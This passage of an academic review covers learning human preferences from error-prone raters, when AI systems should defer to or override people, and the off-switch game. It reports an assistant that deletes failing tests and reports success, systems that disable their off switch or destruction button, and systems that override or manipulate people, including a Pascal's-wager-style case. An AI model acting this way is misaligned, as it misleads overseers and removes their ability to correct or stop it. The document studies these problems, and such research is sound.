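Suppose a rater wants correct answers and doesn't care about length. A correct answer is worth 2 more to them than a wrong one, but checking takes effort, so they skim and only half of this difference affects their choices. Long answers look thorough, which adds 1.5 to the log odds that the rater picks the longer one. (The log odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which the Bradley-Terry model treats as the difference in score.)

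| Longer answer | Shorter answer | Log odds for the longer | Picks the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 92% |
| Correct | Correct | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 | 82% |
| Wrong | Correct | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 | 62% |

The Bradley-Terry model fits these choices perfectly if being correct is worth 1 and being long is worth 1.5. A long wrong answer then scores 1.5 and a short correct one scores 1, so training favours the wrong answer. Collecting more comparisons would only make the developers more confident in these scores. Checking the reward model's predictions on new comparisons wouldn't expose the problem either, because the predictions would be accurate.

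Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes raters with the same kind of rule:

$$\text{log odds} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here Δ is the difference in value that the rater would see after careful thought, β is how much of that difference their attention picks up, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring length. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate the three. For any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the data perfectly. A rater who really likes long answers could therefore make the same choices as the one who skims.

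Reward models favour features like length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models used as judges, and found that they preferred the more structured answer 89.5 per cent of the time and the more verbose one 60.1 per cent of the time. Across all the biases tested, the models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4 per cent of cases. This suggests that the models also exaggerate or misapply patterns in the ratings, so careless raters can't be the whole explanation.

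Uneven attention can also put answers in the wrong order even when raters have no default tendency. In an example from Xing, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. C's faults are obvious next to B but hard to see next to A. With one choice of numbers, raters prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent, and B to C 88 per cent. Most raters prefer the better answer in every pair, yet the Bradley-Terry model ranks B above A because B beats C so clearly. The model assumes that a narrow result means two answers are nearly equal, but the result between A and C is narrow because raters missed most of the difference.

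Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of A beating B and of B beating C should add up to the log odds of A beating C. In 15,001 votes on 32 language models, departures from this rule made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in log odds, compared with 2.5 per cent expected by chance. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Xing notes that differences between voters or between prompts could have caused it.

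Low attention also makes each comparison less informative. Suppose developers know that one of two answers is better by 1 and want to find out which, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. Xing's bound implies that they need at least 4 comparisons if β is 1, and at least 325 if β is 0.1. Xing suggests recording how long raters take, since response times can help distinguish a close comparison from one where the difference is hard to see. But a rater who doesn't check the answers will also be quick.

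### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the reward model's input, such as whether a rater checked an answer, who the rater is, or which instructions the rater followed. They prove that when every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their average chance of beating the others, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. This explains why B ranks above A in Xing's example, where B wins 64 per cent of its comparisons on average and A wins 60 per cent.

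The Borda count may not reflect how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Suppose information about a grant for poor students is worth 20 to the 20 per cent who need it and −1 to everybody else. Its average value is 3.2, but four students in five would rather see something else, so the reward model learns to favour leaving it out. The ranking is usually correct if hidden context affects every answer in the same way, which is true of random slips but not of a habit of favouring long answers.

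Their remedy is to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They tested it on a dataset in which raters had judged some answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless they were, without giving the reward model this information. A standard reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score for 25 per cent of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving harmful answers. One version of the new method, which scored each answer by the low end of its range, reduced this to 13 per cent. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

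The ranges show where ratings conflict, but not whether the cause is a mistake, a difference in taste or a difference in instructions. This method won't detect a bias that all raters share equally if it causes no conflict.

### Other models of the rater

Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues changed the training objective in *KTO* (2024), short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. Raters only have to mark single answers as good or bad. The method borrows from prospect theory the idea that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In simplified form, the value of an answer marked good is

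$$v = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-z)}}$$

where $r$ is the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training started, and $z$ is a baseline that reflects how far the language model has changed overall. For an answer marked bad, $r$ and $z$ swap places. Training increases the total value.

The curve is steep near the baseline and flat far from it, so an answer marked good that lies 5 below the baseline affects training nearly 40 times less than one at the baseline. This helps if the mark was a mistake, and *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) describes the method as resilient to noisy ratings. In Ethayarajh's experiments, the method matched or outperformed methods that use comparisons. Later work has built on it, including *MR-Align* (2025), which aims to make reasoning models more factual.

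These results show how good the trained models are, not whether the method recovers what raters want. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker used prospect theory to remove bias from people's choices. KTO instead builds a similar pattern of bias into the value it maximises, so it offers no particular protection against raters who consistently favour longer answers.

Raters may also have false beliefs about what they are rating, like the person who thinks the cart's buttons are reversed. Lang and Forré propose modelling such beliefs in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). Suppose a coding assistant deletes the tests that failed, then reports that all tests pass. A rater who doesn't know about the deletion approves. If the developers know what the rater believed, they can infer that the rater values working code. If they assume the rater saw everything, they will reward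 deleting tests.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a partial solution by imagining how it will continue, and judge a decision against the alternatives rather than by its result alone. A rater comparing two unfinished lines of reasoning may prefer one that has achieved nothing yet because they expect it to work. If they were more pessimistic about it, they might prefer the other.

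### Do language models expect people to be rational?

A language model can also be the observer, inferring what users want from what they do. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested the assumptions about how people behave in GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3.

They first asked the models to predict people's choices between gambles, using 9,831 problems from the dataset that Peterson and colleagues studied. They compared the predictions with people's actual choices and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payout. The table gives the correlations when the models reasoned in writing before answering.

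| Predictions by | With people's choices | With the highest average payout |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlated with the rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o came closer to human choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

Part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 arises because the human data record the share of people who chose each gamble, while the rule always picks one gamble, as did the models when they reasoned. Even if most people always followed the rule, the correlation between these shares and the rule would be below 1. However, the models still followed the rule closely when Liu and colleagues asked them to predict the shares instead.

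Predicting the same choice for everyone is a mistake when people choose differently. If 65 per cent of people take a gamble, a prediction that everyone will take it has a squared error of 0.12, compared with 0.02 for a prediction of an even split. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote out its reasoning, the correlation between its predictions and people's choices rose slightly, from 0.60 to 0.64, but its average squared error also rose, from 0.137 to 0.160.

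The other test was about inferring preferences. In a 2017 experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues, people saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, taking that sweet instead of two others is stronger evidence than taking it instead of one. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of an observer who applies Bayes' rule to a Boltzmann chooser. Liu and colleagues gave the models the same choices in pairs. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's and 0.95 with the Bayesian observer's. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, its correlation with people's rankings was 0.87.

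GPT-4o therefore interpreted choices much as people do but predicted them rather badly. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that people also overestimate how rational others are. If so, human approval is a poor check on a model's inferences. For example, if an assistant says that someone who always leaves by exit A must prefer it, a rater who makes the same assumption will agree, and training on that approval will reinforce the error.

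But Jern's task gave people no reason to suspect a mistake, since the choosers could see all the sweets and didn't have to plan. People do recognise mistakes when there are signs of them, as Alanqary and colleagues found with the wasted key. The experiment with Jern's task shows that people assume rationality when nothing suggests otherwise, but it doesn't show whether language models would notice the signs that people notice.

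### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated both of these tests on the models of 2026. The closest follow-up uses a guessing game. In one version, 18 players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects random guesses will pick 33, someone who expects the others to pick 33 will pick 22, and perfectly rational players would all pick 0. In an earlier experiment, students averaged 29, so the best number was about 19 and a player who picked 0 would probably have lost.

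In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2024 play 16 versions of the game. The models adjusted to the opponents described to them, but all except Llama tended to pick lower numbers than people had. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost by playing "too smart". The published version included newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. In the 2025 version, the instructions also stated that each model had the same skills and knowledge as its opponents. A model that picked a low number could therefore have failed to play the part of a student, rather than overestimated the students it played against.

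*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models predict people, using 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments. It compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images. The further training made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for following instructions and 0.14 for reasoning, but it is growing. In Qwen's instruction-following models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Telling a model a person's age, nationality and questionnaire results hardly improved its predictions of that person.

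Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct reasoning may overwrite what base models have learned about human heuristics. Further training doesn't have to cause this loss, since Centaur, a model trained on human choices, predicted people better than its base model did, even on new tasks. The researchers could compare only models whose base versions are available, which excludes the leading commercial models.

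Other recent studies examine how models themselves choose, rather than how they predict people will choose, with mixed results. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains by default. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often give rational ones in tasks about beliefs. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), which had models imitate particular people, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 human biases, while the other models reproduced only 5 to 7. In a task where 30 per cent of people always backed the more likely outcome, every model always did so.

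*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that models acquire some biases by mistaking what people do for what they prefer, and that published studies of human bias may make this worse by adding descriptions of biased choices to the training data. If this is right, a model can make this mistake while learning from text, before any rater is involved.

Human-like choices can also come from a different process. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, choose between standard and premium products. Describing a purchase as a treat or an upgrade, rather than a routine replacement, more than doubled how often the average model chose the premium product. A theory of human choice predicts this shift, on the grounds that such descriptions make people care more about quality and less about price. Across the ten models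 for which the researchers could measure the weights given to quality and price, both weights changed as predicted in only 26 per cent of cases. The study compared the models with the theory rather than with people doing the same task. If the theory is right, a researcher who used these models in place of human participants would often see the right choices but infer the wrong preferences about price and quality.

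## Correcting, helping or deferring to a person who may be mistaken

A system that has inferred that a person has made a mistake still has to decide how to respond. It can carry out the request anyway, give them a hint, ask what they want, or act on the preference it has inferred.

Suppose a system estimates an 80 per cent probability that a request is a mistake. Overriding the request gains 1 if it was a mistake and loses 6 if it wasn't. Asking loses 0.2 in time and annoyance. A hint loses 0.05, but only half of the people making a mistake act on it.

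| Response | Expected gain over obeying |
|---|---|
| Override | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4 |
| Give a hint | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.35 |
| Ask, if the answer is reliable | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

The request is probably a mistake, but overriding it is still worse than obeying it. Overriding is better than obeying when the probability of a mistake exceeds 86 per cent, and better than asking when it exceeds about 97 per cent.

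Asking helps less when people often answer wrongly. If 30 per cent of answers are wrong, whether or not the request was a mistake, asking is no better than obeying. The answer can also depend on what caused the mistake. Someone who thinks the cart's buttons are reversed will confirm that they meant to press the right one, so the system should ask which object they want.

### When disobedience pays

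In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives a series of orders and can refuse them. The person knows how much they value each feature of an outcome, and the robot has to infer this from their orders. The robot's "autonomy advantage" is how much more reward it earns for the person, on average, than a robot that always obeys.

If the person never errs, a robot can't do better than to always obey. It can rule out any reward function under which one of the orders so far, including the latest, wasn't the best action, so the latest order is best under all those that remain. If the person sometimes errs, a robot with a correct model can do better by sometimes disobeying. As it learns what the person wants, it eventually follows only the orders that are best for them.

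The robot can eventually help a less rational person more, but it takes longer to learn what they want. Suppose one option is worth 1 more than another. A person with β = 1 orders the worse option 27 per cent of the time, so a robot that knew their preferences would gain them 0.27 per order on average. With β = 0.1, the gain would be 0.48. But each order multiplies the odds between the two possible preferences by 2.7 when β = 1 and by only 1.1 when β = 0.1.

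These gains require the robot's model to include everything the person cares about. Suppose a passenger who gets carsick asks a car to take a straighter road that is slower and uses more fuel. If the car's model includes only time and fuel, and assumes that people dislike spending either, no weighting of the two makes this road the best choice. The car will treat the request as an error and refuse it, however often the passenger repeats it.

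In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacked relevant features could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features was more obedient, but it still eventually reached the full advantage over one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

They also describe a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each order, taken alone, would be the best choice under some set of preferences its model allows. If many would not, the robot keeps obeying. This check improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. However, it detects only orders that the model can't explain. If someone always orders exit A because they search too little for B, a preference for A explains every order,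 and the robot will go on helping them make the mistake.

How the robot estimates preferences also matters. In theory, the best robot combines the orders with a prior, so it needs the right β to weight them correctly. A robot that picks the preferences under which the orders are most probable chooses the same actions whatever β it assumes. It also follows a person's first order whenever its model can explain that order, so Milli and colleagues suggest that it may be safer than the theoretically best robot. Their simulated people made only random errors, so the results don't show that it would be safe with people who make systematic mistakes.

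### The off-switch game

Letting a person switch a machine off is a special case of deferring to them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that is trying to benefit a person but doesn't know the value $U$ of an action to them. The robot can take the action, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

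If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows the action, the robot's gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}$$

A perfectly rational person allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be positive or negative. A robot that is certain of $U$ has nothing to learn from the person, and any chance that they will err is a reason to decide without them.

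Deciding whether to override a request has the same structure, with the override as the proposed action. The table shows the gain from letting the person decide, compared with the better of overriding and obeying, if asking has no downside and the person follows the Boltzmann model.

| Probability of a mistake | Best alternative | Perfect chooser | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Obey, worth 0 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
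| 95% | Override, worth 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.04 | −0.07 |

The system gains less from deferring as it becomes more confident and as the person becomes less rational. When it is confident enough and the person is irrational enough, it does better by overriding the person without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car, unlike the toddler, can determine what it should do.

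They also derive a formula for a robot whose uncertainty about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and a correction is any decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of corrections that depend on what the person wants, and the second is the expected loss if corrections were random. The robot waits only if the benefit exceeds the loss.

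All these calculations use the robot's beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the system in the table puts the probability of a mistake at 95 per cent when it is really 80, and assumes β = 0.5 when the person actually chooses perfectly. It will override the person, expecting to gain 0.65, but will lose 0.4 on average. Letting the person decide would have gained 0.8. The two errors can have the same cause, because if a system leaves out something the person cares about, their choices will look erratic and it may lower its estimate of β.

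Making the robot more uncertain gives it more reason to accept correction, but exaggerated uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grew when the robot had more actions to choose from. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot must learn the person's preferences from their messages. When the person is boundedly rational, uncertainty is again necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone, but it isn't always sufficient. In the original game, the person is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

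### Manipulation

A system can change what someone chooses instead of overriding their choice. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system may show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from their purchases that they really like the products. In the planner-reward framework, a person's policy includes what they would do after being manipulated, drugged or coerced. An observer can therefore say either that manipulation changed the person's reward function or that they have the same one and now pursue it badly.

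Armstrong and Mindermann use the second description to define manipulation. A system overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their policy has high regret, meaning it earns much less of that reward than the best policy would. An informative advertisement that leads someone to a product they want lowers their regret, while a manipulative one raises it. The same test could apply to an online platform that keeps people watching longer than they would prefer. The definition works only if the observer has already identified the person's reward function correctly, which again requires normative assumptions.

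Uncertainty about preferences can give a system a reason to manipulate people. Suppose a person left alone achieves a value of 5. A system could make them spend their spare time counting tiles, which is easy and doesn't interfere with anything else they want. The system estimates a 99 per cent chance that this would add nothing to their life and a 1 per cent chance that the counting would then be what they truly want, with a value of 100. The expected value of manipulating them is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95, which is more than 5, so the system does it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward determines the choice.

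If the person makes mistakes, the system can raise their expected reward without the unlikely reward function, by forcing them to act as a perfect planner would. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the "darker side" of Milli and colleagues' argument for disobedience, and their own definition of overriding doesn't rule it out, because it measures only regret and gives no separate weight to self-determination. The definition also has no natural default, so failing to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding them too. In the station example, an assistant that didn't mention exit B would override the person as much as one that hid the sign.

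### Preserving people's options

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a system that doesn't try to infer what a person wants. It instead tries to preserve their ability to achieve whatever they might want. For each possible goal $g$, the system estimates $C_g$, the probability that the person would achieve the goal if they had it, discounted for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

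$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where ζ is above 1, so that reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. Someone who can choose between two outcomes with certainty then has a power of 1 bit, while someone who gets one of the two by the toss of a coin has −1. When the system adds up power across people, it gives extra weight to those with the least.

The estimates depend on how people choose. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which takes the same approach, models people as partly habitual and partly Boltzmann-rational:

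$$\pi(a \mid s,g) = \nu\,\pi_0(a \mid s,g) + (1-\nu)\,\pi_\beta(a \mid s,g)$$

Heitzig and Potham give an example in which a person follows a habit $\pi_0$, which can reflect social norms, with probability ν and otherwise follows the Boltzmann model. But their main results assume that the person either always follows the Boltzmann model or makes mistakes at a fixed rate.

Offering more options can make things worse for a person who makes mistakes when choosing. If the option the person wants is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing, the system would offer about six options to a Boltzmann chooser with β = 2, but only two to one with β = 1, who makes more mistakes. The possibility of a mistake is also a reason for the system to ask for confirmation. Suppose someone gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time and discounts each step by a factor of 0.99. The discounted probability that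 they get what they want is 0.89 if the system obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the system asks once.

The system usually allows people to pause it, unless they would do so too often or depend too much on its help. But under most of the conditions Heitzig and Potham examined, it disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose the power it gives them. Heitzig and Potham also warn that the system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people achieve their goals. So the proposal doesn't remove the conflict between helping people and letting them decide.

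The approach still needs a model of the person. The system has to know what people would do under every possible goal, including goals they don't have, which is what a planner describes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observed behaviour can't determine this. If the system assumes β = 1 for someone whose β is 2, it will withhold four options that person could have used. The evidence so far consists of proofs and toy examples, and Heitzig and Potham say the approach needs testing with real people.

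### Is there a true preference to recover?

Most of these methods assume that a person has a preference behind their mistakes. Economists who make this assumption treat departures from rational choice theory as errors and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this imagines a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, a picture they consider psychologically and philosophically problematic. In inverse reinforcement learning terms, the reward function belongs to the inner agent and the planner is the shell.

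Suppose someone choosing between cake and fruit takes whichever is at the front of the counter. The display may be distorting their real preference, or they may have no preference between the two that is independent of the display. If they have none, correcting their reasoning wouldn't reveal one, and an assistant that claimed to have found one would be imposing its own choice.

One reply is that purified preferences don't require an inner agent. *On the Econ within*, Infante and colleagues' answer to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, acknowledges that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which is about whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how well the person reasons. On this view, consistent preferences can be a standard for judging choices even if nothing inside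 the person already meets it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's finding that participants often changed their choices to fit rules they had accepted gives this view some support. But consistency alone doesn't settle what the person at the counter should eat, since always taking cake is as consistent as always taking fruit.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid the problem by defining welfare from choices alone. Roughly, $x$ is better than $y$ for a person if they never choose $y$ when $x$ is available. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* explains that this requires no unverifiable assumptions about the objectives behind people's choices. The criterion never overrules a choice, but it often leaves options unranked. The person at the station takes A on some days and B on others, so the criterion doesn't rank the exits. Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements, and an economist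 could exclude the days when B was hard to find. The remaining choices would favour B, but excluding those days assumes that the choices made on them were mistakes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) and question whether AI systems should be aligned with preferences at all. They argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of people's values, that some values may not be comparable on a single scale, and that a rational person need not maximise expected utility. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone affected help negotiate these standards. For example, a standard might require an assistant to point out an apparent mistake once and then obey unless somebody could get hurt.

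Heitzig and Potham, who also avoid inferring people's actual goals, doubt that an approach based on values would be easier. They think it would require a system to understand even more about what things mean to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues need only a weaker form of the preference model, in which people's choices tend to follow a utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann also keep the model, and hope that a few normative assumptions will be enough to make it work.

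Those who keep the preference model can also argue that standards contain hidden trade-offs. A system that overrides requests when it is 90 per cent sure of a mistake, but not when it is 80 per cent sure, behaves as if a wrong override does between four and nine times as much harm as a right one does good. People can check and criticise this ratio if it is written down. But the ratio doesn't have to come from an inferred reward function, since a hospital and its patients could agree on it without anyone working out what each patient really wants.
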